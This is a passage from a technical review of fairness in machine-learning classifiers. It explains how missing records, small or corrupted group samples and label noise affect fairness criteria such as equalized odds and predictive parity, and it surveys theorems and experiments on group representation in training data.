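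Predictive parity can be mismeasured under this pattern. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 people in B positive, of whom 500 each have a 90% chance of being truly positive and 500 each have a 70% chance. If half of those with a 70% chance go missing, measured precision rises from 0.80 to 0.83. Calibration is more robust. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that if omission depends only on features and group, the best possible score based on both is calibrated within each group in the full population as well as in the data. That guarantee fails if omission depends on the label. If omission depends on label and features together, none of the criteria is guaranteed to carry over from the data to the full population, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that fairness evaluations on unrepresentative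 data may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the records went missing.

The table gives the measurements for group B in the running example. In group A, the base rate and the share labelled positive are both 0.5, and the other three figures are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Missing records of B | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share labelled positive | Precision | Criteria measured correctly |
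|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | All |
| Half of everyone, at random | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | All |
| Half of the positives | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | Equal opportunity and equalized odds |
| Half of those with features that the classifier labels negative | 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.8 | Calibration and, in this example, predictive parity |

### When missing records hide a conflict

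Label-dependent omission can also hide a real difference in base rates. Suppose group B really has 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, a base rate of 1/3, while group A's base rate is 1/2. If half of B's negatives go missing, the table holds 500 positives and 500 negatives for B, and B's base rate appears to be 1/2, the same as A's.

A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups labels 500 of B's 1,000 records positive, and 400 of those labels are right. Its selection rate of 0.5 and precision of 0.8 match those for A, so it appears to meet equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity. When the bank or hospital applies it to the population, it labels 600 of the 1,500 people in B positive, and 400 of those labels are right. The selection rate for B is then 0.4 and the precision 0.67. Equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity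 and predictive parity fail. No useful classifier that produces both false positives and false negatives could have met all three criteria in this population.

The missing negatives changed B's base rate by accident, but people also change base rates deliberately when they balance a dataset, discarding B's negatives or duplicating its positives until the two groups' rates match. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, note that deliberately up- or downsampling classes commonly shifts base rates like this. Balancing also hides the minimum error that demographic parity imposes. On the balanced table, parity sets no minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, but in the population that sum must still be at least 1/6.

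Balancing a dataset does not change how many people in group B repay their loans or fall ill, so it cannot remove a real difference in base rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* recommends removing the difference by addressing its causes in society.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a related case in which equal base rates made classifiers look fairer than they were, though the cause was wrong labels rather than missing records. Using data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring, Sariola and colleagues equalized the base rates across groups, and some classifiers then looked unbiased by the usual measures. When they corrected the biased labels in the test data, a disparity of 10% remained.

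### Why the data cannot settle the question

Suppose a table shows a base rate of 1/2 in group A and 1/3 in group B. If the table is complete, the difference is real. But both true base rates could be 1/2 if the table is missing half of B's positives, or 1/3 if it is missing half of A's negatives. Favier and colleagues prove that label-dependent omission could produce any observed gap from a population with equal base rates. The proof holds for any set of features, so recording more about each person would not reveal which explanation is correct, and neither would collecting more records in the same way. By the same odds rule, a table with equal base rates could come from a population with unequal ones.

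Wrong labels are easier to rule out than missing records as the full explanation for a gap in base rates. In a toy dataset from Favier and colleagues, 45 of 63 male candidates and 10 of 37 female candidates have positive labels. All the men with doctorates are positive, and all those with only a bachelor's degree are negative. If these shares are exact, random label flipping cannot have affected the men, because it would have created exceptions to that pattern, so their true base rate is 71%. The women's labels are consistent with a true base rate of at most 41%, so flipped labels cannot explain the whole gap. Missing records could explain it if the table had lost about 85% of the positive women and no one else.

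Choosing between these explanations requires knowledge that isn't in the table. Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal true base rates, and cite evidence that for some alleged crimes, groups that offend at similar rates are arrested at very different rates. The same assumption would be clearly wrong for breast cancer in men and women, an example from Parikh and colleagues.

A sample of B from the target population can also help, even without labels. If omission depends only on the label, the true and false positive rates measured on the data are right, and the selection-rate formula can be solved for the true base rate:

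p = (share labelled positive in the population − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, if the classifier labels half of the new sample positive, p = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1/2, and the gap in the table is not real. If it labels 40% positive, p = 1/3, and the gap is real. Asiaee and Aryan estimate base rates from unlabelled data in each group, and their two methods gave nearly identical results with 500 or more people per group.

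The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption about how records were omitted. When half the people with unpromising features were missing from B, the true positive rate measured in the data was 0.89 and the false positive rate was 0.33. With these rates and the population's selection rate of 0.5, the formula gives a base rate of 0.3, but the group's true base rate is 0.5.

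## How too few examples limit accuracy and equalized odds

Even when group B's records are a representative sample of the group, having too few of them can make a model worse for B than for A. B has little weight in training if it makes up a small share of the records, and the model's estimates for B are unreliable if the number of B records is small. Collecting more records of everyone in the same proportions improves the estimates but doesn't change B's weight.

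### Share and count

Training usually minimizes the average error over all records, so each group is weighted by its share of the records. This weighting matters most when one model has to serve both groups, which many people think US lending law requires. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this case for linear models, where each group has its own best coefficients. If the model has a single coefficient and its feature varies equally in both groups, the coefficient with the lowest average squared error is the average of the groups' best coefficients, weighted by share. When group A supplies 90% of the records, that coefficient lies a tenth of the way from A's best value to group B's. Squared error grows with the square of the distance from a group's best value, so using the shared coefficient adds 81 times as much error for B as for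 A (0.9² against 0.1²).

A designer could give the groups equal weight instead. If the distance between the two groups' best values is set to 1, B's added error falls from 0.81 to 0.25, while A's rises from 0.01 to 0.25. The average added error over the population rises from 0.09 to 0.25. More records would not change these figures, because they are calculated for the best single rule under each weighting, not for an estimate of that rule.

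If the model is free to fit a different rule to each group, B's share matters much less and its count matters more. A rate r estimated from m people has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

√(r × (1 − r) / m)

For a true positive rate of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.018 with 500 positive records, 0.057 with 50 and 0.18 with 5. Halving the error takes four times as many records. A learning algorithm chooses a rule by comparing error rates in the training data, so chance errors of this size can lead it to a rule that is worse for group B.

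The number of usable records in a group depends on the fairness criterion. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out that equal opportunity uses only a group's positive records, while demographic parity uses all of them. With 50 records from group B and a base rate of 10%, the true positive rate is estimated from five people. If the true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2, the standard error is 0.18 for the true positive rate and 0.06 for the share labelled positive. Equalized odds uses both rates, so its precision is limited by the number of records with the group's rarer label.

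Fallah and colleagues prove that the gap between the errors of the estimated model and those of its target shrinks roughly with the inverse square roots of the two groups' sample sizes. Estimation may also raise one group's error and lower the other's while overall error rises only slightly, so the balance between the groups differs from the one the designer intended.

They also show that if the designer already knows how the features are distributed, more of the records should come from groups that have more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more variable features. If the designer does not know the distribution, there is another source of error. The best compromise between the groups depends on how much the features vary in each, so misestimating that variation shifts the compromise even if both groups' coefficients are known exactly. This error grows with the difference between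 the groups, and for very different groups the best plan is to collect similar numbers of records from each.

### A lower bound set by the minority count

In the worst case, no algorithm can make up for much of the shortage of B's records by learning from A's unless the two groups resemble each other. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) prove this in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*.

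In the setting Chatterji and colleagues study, each record has one feature x, between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no label. The classifier is trained on n_maj records from the majority group and n_min from the minority, with each record's group identified. It is then tested on a population in which the groups are equally common. The population can be anything that meets a smoothness condition, which stops the data from changing abruptly as x changes. A classifier's excess error is its error minus that of the best possible classifier, and the researchers look for the lowest excess error that an algorithm can guarantee across all such populations.

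One version of the problem has two groups with the same relation between x and the label but different distributions of x. Their overlap τ is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if the groups have no values of x in common. For every algorithm, the worst-case excess error is at least

1 / (200 × (n_min × (2 − τ) + n_maj × τ)^(1/3))

The sum in the inner brackets works like a count of useful records. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority records, it is 200 when τ is 0, 299 when τ is 0.01 and 5,150 when τ is 0.5. If everyone in A has x below 0.5 and everyone in B has x above 0.5, even unlimited records of A give almost no information about the right labels for B. The theorem assumes that both groups follow the same relation. If they don't, A's records should be even less useful.

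In the other version, the "groups" are the two labels, one of which is rare. The bound is then 1/(600 × n_min^(1/3)), no matter how many records have the common label. The learner must judge which label is more likely at each x, and knowing exactly how one label is distributed is not enough to do that. Because the labels are equally common in the test population, the error is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. This version is therefore directly relevant to equalized odds in a group with many negative records and few positive ones.

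The cube root comes from a population that is hard to learn. The range of x is divided into K slices, and within each slice the odds tilt slightly towards one label in one half and towards the other label in the other half. The smoothness condition limits the tilt to about 1/K. Detecting a tilt that small takes about K² records, but n minority records leave only n/K per slice. When K is about n^(1/3), each slice has about as many records as detection requires, so the learner still gets the direction of the tilt wrong in a sizeable fraction of the slices. Each mistake raises the error rate within that slice by about 1/K.

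Halving this excess error therefore takes eight times as many minority records. The bound shows which records matter, but its constants are too small to predict the size of a real gap. With 100 minority records and no overlap, the bound is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Undersampling means discarding majority records at random until the groups are the same size. Chatterji and colleagues then divide the range of x into about n_min^(1/3) bins and predict the more common label in each. The excess error of this method is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3), which matches the lower bound for a rare label and for groups with little overlap. In these cases, no algorithm can improve on undersampling's worst-case excess error by more than a constant factor. Undersampling is optimal only in that sense. It adds no information about B, and the records it discards would have helped little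 in these cases. When the groups overlap a lot, the majority records are useful and discarding them may reduce accuracy.

Results on benchmark data mostly agree with this. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, undersampling discarded 97% of the data and reached 85.6% accuracy in the worst-served group, compared with 86.9% for the best method. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it reached 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method, so some methods can exploit structure that is absent in the worst case. Chatterji and colleagues also trained image classifiers starting from 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog photographs raised accuracy by about 6%, while adding only cat photographs made little or no difference.

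### The rates that both groups can reach

A model trained on too few examples of group B usually has a lower true positive rate for that group at any given false positive rate. Requiring equalized odds then extends that loss to group A, as Hardt and colleagues show geometrically.

Each classifier can be plotted as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical. A perfect classifier is in the top left corner, and labelling people at random gives a point on the diagonal. A score gives a curve because each cutoff produces a different pair of rates. A designer can also reach any point on the straight line between two cutoffs' points by choosing at random between the cutoffs. The achievable region for a group is therefore everything between the diagonal and the group's curve, after using these lines to fill in any dents in the curve.

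Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both regions. At each false positive rate, the designer can achieve at most the lower of the two groups' true positive rates. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) adds that the result is no better than the weakest group's performance and often worse. For example, if the curves cross, group A sets the limit at some false positive rates and group B at others.

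Suppose that at a false positive rate of 0.1 the model can reach a true positive rate of 0.90 in A but only 0.75 in B. To satisfy equalized odds at that false positive rate, A has to come down to 0.75. The designer can do this by ignoring the scores of 18.75% of the people in A and approving a random tenth of them:

0.8125 × 0.90 + 0.1875 × 0.10 = 0.75

The false positive rate stays at 0.1. In the running example, A has 4,000 qualified applicants, so 600 of them lose an approval the model would otherwise have given them, and nobody in B gains one.

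The designer could instead aim for a true positive rate of 0.90 in both groups. Suppose B reaches that rate only when its false positive rate is 0.3. Equalized odds would then require a false positive rate of at least 0.3 in A too, even though the model can achieve 0.1 there. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so the designer could use a separate cutoff for each group and keep A's false positive rate at 0.1. No one in A would lose a deserved approval and no decisions would be random, but more people in B would get loans they can't repay.

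A shortage of records therefore never makes equalized odds impossible, since labelling everyone at random satisfies it. The shortage limits how good a classifier can be while satisfying it. Hardt and colleagues prove a bound that applies to the best equalized-odds classifier derived from an imperfect score. For an error cost scaled between 0 and 1, its expected cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most

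2√2 × d

where d measures how far the score is from the ideal one. To find d, compare the share of people above each cutoff under the two scores, separately for the positives and negatives of each group, and take the largest difference. Because d is a maximum, a score that is nearly ideal for A but poor for B still has a large d. If the largest difference is 0.05, and it occurs among B's positives, the bound is 0.14.

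Their analysis ignores sampling error by treating the rates in each group as known. With only 50 positive records of B, a measured true positive rate of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.06, so two groups with equal measured rates could easily differ by that much in the population.

Improving the model for B helps both groups. If more records raise B's true positive rate from 0.75 to 0.85 at the same false positive rate, A's can rise to 0.85 as well. In the running example, 100 more qualified people in B and 400 more in A would be approved. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage of equalized odds, because it gives a decision-maker who wants an accurate classifier a reason to predict well for every group.

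### Which limits more records would remove

Adding records of group B won't always raise its true positive rate, because B's features may be less informative. For example, Fallah and colleagues note that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate the two causes by defining a limit, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach with unlimited data and computing power for a given population, set of features and permitted fairness gap. Aleatoric discrimination is the part of the problem that remains at this limit, and epistemic discrimination is how far an actual model falls short of it.

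In the example above, if unlimited records would raise B's true positive rate from 0.75 to 0.85, and A's is 0.90, then 0.10 of the 0.15 gap is epistemic and 0.05 is aleatoric. Epistemic discrimination also covers poor choices of model, and Wang and colleagues point out that more data will not help if the type of model cannot represent the group. A shortage of records may therefore explain only part of an epistemic gap.

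To compute the limit, Wang and colleagues describe a classifier by the share of each group's positives and negatives that it gives each label. With two groups and two labels, this makes a table of eight numbers from which accuracy and the fairness gaps can be calculated. Finding the best table is easy, but many tables do not correspond to any classifier. For example, if the features carry no information about group or label, every classifier must treat the positives and negatives of both groups alike. Wang and colleagues use David Blackwell's 1953 theorem to describe the possible tables, and an algorithm that rules out impossible ones step by step. The result is an upper estimate of the limit. Without Blackwell's conditions, the estimate was close to perfect accuracy at every permitted fairness gap, which is too loose to be useful.

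Wang and colleagues applied this to census income data, the COMPAS data and two other data sets, and compared five existing fairness methods with the limit for equalized odds. The best methods came close to the limit, and they conclude that new methods for such data could improve little on existing ones. However, they trained and tested each method on the whole data set, treating it as the population. This removes sampling error by design, so the experiment cannot show how far a model trained on 50 records of B falls short of the limit.

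In another experiment, they erased feature values at random and filled each gap with the feature's most common value. They erased 10% of the values for men in the census data and for white defendants in COMPAS, and 10%, 50% or 70% for women and Black defendants. As the gaps in the disadvantaged group's data grew, both the limit and the accuracy of a leading fairness method fell. Recording the missing values would restore that accuracy, but adding more records with the same gaps would not.

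The limit thus depends on the features as recorded. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) similarly proves that no decision system using the same features can beat a related frontier. It also finds that the best achievable rules apply separate cutoffs to each group's probabilities of success, and that some of these rules reject people whose probability is too high. A system at the limit can therefore still be unfair to individuals within a group.

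### When some of the records are wrong

So far we have assumed that the few records of B are correct. If some are wrong, the same number of errors can affect a larger share of a small group than of a large one. Replacing 1% of all records can affect about 5% of a group that makes up 20% of the data, but half of a group that makes up 2%.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, turn this into a limit on every learning method. In their model each record has a probability α of falling into the hands of an adversary, who knows the population and the learning algorithm and can replace the record with anything. They construct cases in which, with a probability of at least one half, the learned classifier's gap in selection rates exceeds that of the best available classifier by at least

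α / (2 × P_A × P_B × (1 − α))

where P_A and P_B are the groups' shares of the population and the gap cannot exceed 1. With α at 1%, the excess gap is 0.03 if B is 20% of the population and 0.26 if B is 2%. For equal opportunity, B's positives as a share of the whole population take the place of P_A × P_B. With a base rate of 1/2, the excess gap in true positive rates is 0.05 if B is 20% of the population and 0.51 if it is 2%.

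The proof uses two populations that differ only in two rare kinds of people. In each population, the adversary inserts records typical of the other until the corrupted data look exactly the same in both. Each population has a different best classifier, but the data do not reveal which population they came from. More data would not help, because the additional records would be corrupted in the same way. Repairing the data before training would not help either, because the repair could use only the corrupted records. In a related construction, the learned classifier has the best possible accuracy but an unnecessarily large gap in selection rates, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the gap.

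These are worst cases in which the learner can choose between only two classifiers. Konstantinov and Lampert acknowledge that a learner able to give everyone the same label would satisfy both criteria whatever the adversary did.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give the learner more freedom by letting it replace some of a classifier's predictions with random ones. The accuracy loss an adversary can cause then depends heavily on the criterion. For demographic parity and calibration, the loss is at most proportional to α. For equal opportunity, it can be proportional to √α, which is much larger when α is small. For example, if a classifier finds 95% of the positives in both groups, an adversary can make B's rate look like 100% by changing a few records. The learner must then find almost every positive in A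 or miss more of them in B. For equalized odds and predictive parity, the loss can be large even when α is tiny, provided B is also rare. The adversary can add a copy of each of B's records with the opposite label, which makes B's labels look random. Predictive parity then requires positive predictions in A to be equally unreliable.

This more hopeful result concerns accuracy in the population, but the fairness criterion only has to hold on the corrupted data. Blum and colleagues note that overall accuracy can stay high even when almost all the information about B has been lost. They contrast their adversary with the milder omissions that Blum and Stangl studied, where records go missing in a pattern simple enough that a fairness constraint can help a learner recover. The impossibility results apply to a repair method that assumes nothing about what went wrong with the data.

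### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

A broader claim comes from Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, which argues that disparity is unavoidable in learning systems even with clean data, and that strict fairness can require exponentially many records. The theorems compare the average cost of a rule, such as its error rate, inside a subgroup b and outside it:

ε = (cost outside b) / (cost inside b)

Parity means that ε is 1. The proofs support less than the argument claims.

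The first theorem concerns tasks where even the best rule makes some errors in group b. At parity, the average error over everyone must be at least the lowest error achievable in b. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 0.2 in b and zero for everyone else. Parity then requires an average error of at least 0.2, while the most accurate rule has an average error of 0.04 if b is a fifth of the population. Accuracy and parity conflict here because b is harder to predict. If the lowest achievable error is 0.1 both inside and outside b, the most accurate rule already has parity, contrary to Than's gloss that any rule is "either bad or unfair".

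Than presents demographic parity and equalized odds as instances of the same framework, with the selection rate or an error rate as the cost. But the theorem requires a cost that no rule can reduce to zero, so it does not apply to any of these rates alone. A rule that labels nobody positive has a selection rate and false positive rate of zero, and a rule that labels everybody positive has a false negative rate of zero.

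The second theorem is about finite data, so it comes closest to the problem of too few examples. It covers populations in which a perfect rule exists, and replaces the cost inside b with a floor c whenever the cost is lower. For any learner and any number of records n, there is a population in which the expected value of ε is at least 1/4. A learner with equal errors in both groups has an ε of 1 (if the errors are above the floor), which satisfies that bound, so the theorem does not show that disparity is unavoidable.

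The proof doesn't depend on b being small, either. It gives everyone in b the same label and divides everyone outside b into at least 2n cells with randomly chosen labels. The n records can fall in at most half of the cells, and the learner can only guess in the rest, so its expected error outside b is at least 1/4. The hard cases all lie outside b, whether b is 5% of the population or 95%. The lower bound of Chatterji and colleagues is much better evidence that small groups are harder to learn, because it includes the number of minority examples.

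The claim about exponentially many records rests on letting the floor c shrink as n grows. Than derives a minimum overall error of

c × (1 − p_b) / 4

where p_b is the share of b, and infers that a slowly shrinking floor forces error to fall slowly. But c is part of the measure of disparity and places no constraint on the learner. The proof has already shown that the error outside b is at least 1/4, so the overall error in that population is at least (1 − p_b)/4 for every value of c. Choosing a different floor changes the reported ratio and nothing about how many records the learner needs.

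The third theorem applies the first theorem's inequality to a restricted type of model, replacing the lowest possible error in b with the lowest that this type of model can achieve. This version is sound, and the limit it describes is easy to mistake for a shortage of data. Suppose the qualified applicants in B have middling values of some feature, and the model can apply only one cutoff to it. More records from B would help find the best cutoff, but any cutoff would still misclassify many people in B. A model that could use two cutoffs would avoid this problem.

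## What experiments find when a group's share of the training data changes

Ceccon and colleagues found that deleting training records from the disadvantaged group, B, hardly changed the gap between the groups. They deleted 20%, 80% or all of group B's training records at random, kept the test data intact, and measured equal opportunity as group A's true positive rate minus group B's. If a shortage of records makes a model worse for group B, deleting more of them should have widened the gap.

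Five of their data sets are tabular, covering income, reoffending, local crime, employment and credit, and two are collections of medical images. They trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. They used no fairness constraints and left group membership out of the inputs. The table shows the average gap over ten training runs, with logistic regression results for the tabular data. An asterisk marks a change from the first column that is statistically significant at the 1% level.

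| Data set and disadvantaged group | None deleted | 20% deleted | 80% deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21* |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29* |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Crime, communities classed as non-white | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
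| German credit, applicants aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.04* | 0.03 | 0.06* |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Deleting 80% of the group never changed the average gap by more than 0.03. Deleting the whole group made a significant difference in three cases. In one of them, unmarried people in the income data, the gap shrank.

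Wrong labels did much more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as it did when they deleted every woman. With 20% of positive labels flipped, deleting the disadvantaged group narrowed the average gap in six of the eight cases, though most of those changes were small compared with the variation between runs. They conclude that the fairness literature overemphasizes under-representation in training data. They advise developers who have only a few good records of a disadvantaged group to use them for testing rather than training, but warn against treating the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

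A group's size can still affect how much harm wrong labels do. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, mislabelled one subgroup at a time in a mammogram dataset. The effect on what the model learned depended on how large the subgroup was and how easily the model could tell it apart. The labels used to choose the model's cutoff also mattered. When the mislabelled subgroup was large and easy to tell apart, its true positive rate was 0.898 with a cutoff chosen on correct labels and 0.518 with one chosen on wrong labels.

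Some of the flat rows in the table are weak evidence that the gap stayed the same. The German credit data have 1,000 records, so a test set of one tenth contains only about 11 young applicants who are good risks. The gap's standard deviation between runs was 0.13, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change of less than about 0.1. The crime data are similarly noisy. The income results are much more precise, and they also show almost no change until the whole group is removed from the training data.

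Other experiments have found that raising a group's share helps it, harms it or has no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many of the group's records remain and in whether a model can learn the right rule for B from A's records. The choice of fairness metric and the source of the extra records explain some of the rest.

### How many records remain

Deleting 80% of the women's records from the Adult training data still left over 2,000 women, because the full dataset has more than 45,000 records, about a third of them women. Logistic regression correctly identified 53% of the high-earning women when the training data included all the women's records, 53% with a fifth of them, and 41% with none.

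Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, found the same pattern with a different design. They kept the total number of records fixed and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. On the Adult data, the share had little effect on either group except at the extremes, whether they divided people by race, age or sex.

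A small medical study is consistent with this. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* varied the mix of Black and white patients used to train a model that outlines the prostate on a scan. The model was significantly less accurate for Black patients only when its training data included none of them (p = 0.03). The model performed best for both groups when trained on an equal mix. The test set had only 32 matched pairs of patients, so the study could have missed moderate differences at the other mixes.

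These designs change a group's share and its count together. In 2021, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues separated the two in part of *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, a study of about 3,000 neural networks. The task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones in images with coloured backgrounds, where blue stood for the disadvantaged group. As the blue share fell from 50% to 0.1% (25 blue images and 24,975 red ones), accuracy on blue images and the fairness scores fell for all nine methods, seven of which aim to reduce bias.

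They then kept the share at 0.1% but used data sets up to 1,000 times larger. At the largest size, there were as many blue images as there had been images in the whole original set. An ordinary network gained little, which suggests that its problem was the low share. One of the strongest bias-reducing methods did improve, so the low count had limited it, but it still did worse than on balanced data. MNIST, the source of the digits, has only 70,000 images, so the enlarged sets must reuse many of them. The ordinary network might have gained more from new digits.

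Reddy and colleagues also report that fairness fell on the Adult data when a group's share dropped from 50% to 1%. This result is harder to interpret because they changed the share by moving the age cutoff between the two groups, which also changed who was in the disadvantaged group.

### Whether one rule fits both groups

Records from group A cannot replace records from group B when features relate to the label differently in the two groups. Borza and colleagues give the example of the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 with almost entirely white participants. The study produced a formula for heart disease risk that was inaccurate for non-white patients. When researchers used the same risk factors but estimated their weights from racially diverse groups, the formula predicted risk about equally well across racial groups.

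A model that isn't given group membership can fit a separate rule to B only if it can infer membership from other features. Ceccon and colleagues scored how well the other features identify the group, from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). In the three cases where deleting the whole group made a significant difference, the scores were 0.93, 0.99 and 1.00. On the COMPAS and employment data, where the scores were about 0.7, the gap barely changed. The crime data scored 0.98 and showed no significant change with logistic regression, but with random forests the gap fell from 0.33 to 0.16. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if B's records matter mainly when a model can use them to treat B differently.

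*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varies each subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% on four image and text data sets. It finds that existing explanations, including the common assumption that under-represented groups gain from a larger share, do not reliably predict the effect of these changes. It proposes that a better predictor is latent separability, meaning how distinct the groups are in the model's internal representation of the data.

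In the Adult data, deleting a group's training records raised a random forest's true positive rate for unmarried people but lowered it for women. Of the unmarried people in these data, 7% earn over $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained on both can learn that signs of being unmarried predict a low income, and will then overlook many unmarried people who earn more. It cannot learn this when the records of unmarried people are deleted, and the true positive rate for them rose from 0.35 to 0.51. For women the rate fell from 0.54 to 0.34, probably because of a field that records family relationships. Being a husband or a wife goes with a higher income in these data, but the value "wife" almost disappears when women's records are deleted, so the model can learn the pattern only for husbands.

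### When more records widen the gap

In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) distinguish two effects on the gap between groups. Sample size bias is the gap when a model learns from m records, minus the gap when it learns from the largest sample available. Underrepresentation bias is the gap at a given ratio of the groups, minus the gap at the ratio found in the population, with the total number of records fixed. They drew 30 samples for each setting from three standard data sets, trained a model on each sample and averaged the results.

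Their most surprising results come from data they altered so that 90% of men and 10% of women had the positive outcome. Small samples then gave smaller gaps than large ones, and very unequal samples gave smaller gaps than balanced ones. When the two groups had equal base rates, very unequal samples gave larger gaps, as most people would expect. The difference in base rates therefore determined the direction of the effect and also affected its size. Sample size bias reached 0.38 with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, but was close to zero when both were 0.5.

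In these experiments, unlike those of Ceccon and colleagues, the models could use sex as an input. They relied on it little when trained on few records, but heavily when trained on more, because it was then a strong predictor. Suppose there are 1,000 women, of whom 100 are positive. A model that has learned little about women might have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, giving 20 missed positives and 180 false positives. A model that has learned how rarely women are positive might have rates of 0.4 and 0.02, giving 60 missed positives and 18 false positives. The second model makes 78 errors instead of 200, but it correctly identifies only 40 of the positive women instead of 80. In this example, more data make the model more accurate for women but worse on equal opportunity.

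Zhioua and colleagues found the same thing when they imitated ordinary data collection by training models on 100 men from the Dutch census and between 2 and 100 women. As they added women at random, the gap between men and women grew on every measure but one. It also grew when they kept 100 women and added men, which lowered the women's share, so the share was not the cause. Adding only women with positive outcomes narrowed the gap, but it also raised the women's base rate in the training data.

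Zhioua and colleagues describe the smaller gaps from small samples as underestimates of discrimination. That description fits when a developer wants to predict how a later model, trained on more data, will behave. But they tested their models on sets the size of the population, so the smaller gap is a real property of the model trained on few records and would appear when that model is used.

The measured effect also depends on the metric. Gaps in overall error and in the area under the curve (AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative) changed much less with sample size and group ratio than gaps in true or false positive rates, so a study that reports only AUC could miss a large change in equal opportunity. Equal opportunity can also show little change when another metric shifts. On the skin images of Ceccon and colleagues, deleting 80% of the dark-skinned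 patients had no significant effect on equal opportunity, but the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) went from −0.01 to 0.04.

Reddy and colleagues found further evidence that a group's base rate can matter more than its share of the training data. In one experiment, half of the training images still had blue backgrounds, but those backgrounds appeared on 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd ones. Accuracy and fairness on balanced test data fell further than when blue images were merely rare.

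### Where the extra records come from

Most experiments add or remove a random sample of a group, but a hospital network that wants more records of a minority has to get them from particular hospitals. Borza and colleagues compared the two approaches using data on 48,612 intensive-care patients. When they sampled from all patients, raising a group's share improved the model's AUC for that group or did no harm. When they chose hospitals to reach the desired share, raising some groups beyond their share of the test data made the model worse for everyone. This happened when they grouped patients by ethnicity and by sex. They attribute the harm to selecting by hospital, because two strategies for choosing hospitals gave nearly the same result.

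In this experiment the group's share was right but the selection was skewed, since patients from hospitals with many minority patients may not resemble minority patients elsewhere. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), another intensive-care study, likewise finds no statistically significant relationship between raising a subgroup's share and the model's performance for it. Adding samples often did not help, even when they came from the same source.

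In Borza and colleagues' intensive-care data, direct sampling could equalize AUC between groups only for age. For ethnicity and for sex, the same group had the higher AUC at every mix of training data.

### Model capacity and noisy labels

Borza and colleagues suspected that some groups are simply harder to learn. They tested this on the Adult data with models built from many small decision trees, making the trees deeper and more numerous. Gaps in AUC, true positive rate and true negative rate generally shrank as the models became more complex, whatever the groups' shares, and overall accuracy usually rose. Accuracy fell somewhat for the most complex models, but most of the gain in fairness had come before that point. On this data set, improving the model increased fairness more than changing the groups' shares did.

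Ceccon and colleagues saw little change with either simple or flexible models until the whole group was removed, so model capacity does not explain the flat results. Once the group was gone, the effect was larger for flexible models. The gap for women reached 0.30 with random forests and 0.21 with logistic regression.

Borza and colleagues also give a formula for how noisy labels affect the number of records a group needs. In their model there is one feature, each group has its own cutoff, and σ measures how noisy a group's labels are. With n records of each group, the expected difference in error is

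√(2/π) × (σ_B/√n_B − σ_A/√n_A)

The difference is zero when n_B/n_A = σ_B²/σ_A². If B's labels are twice as noisy as A's, B needs four times as many records as A, so matching the population's shares would leave B worse off. The formula covers only the error from misplacing the cutoff, so B could still have more errors in total.

### Faces and X-rays

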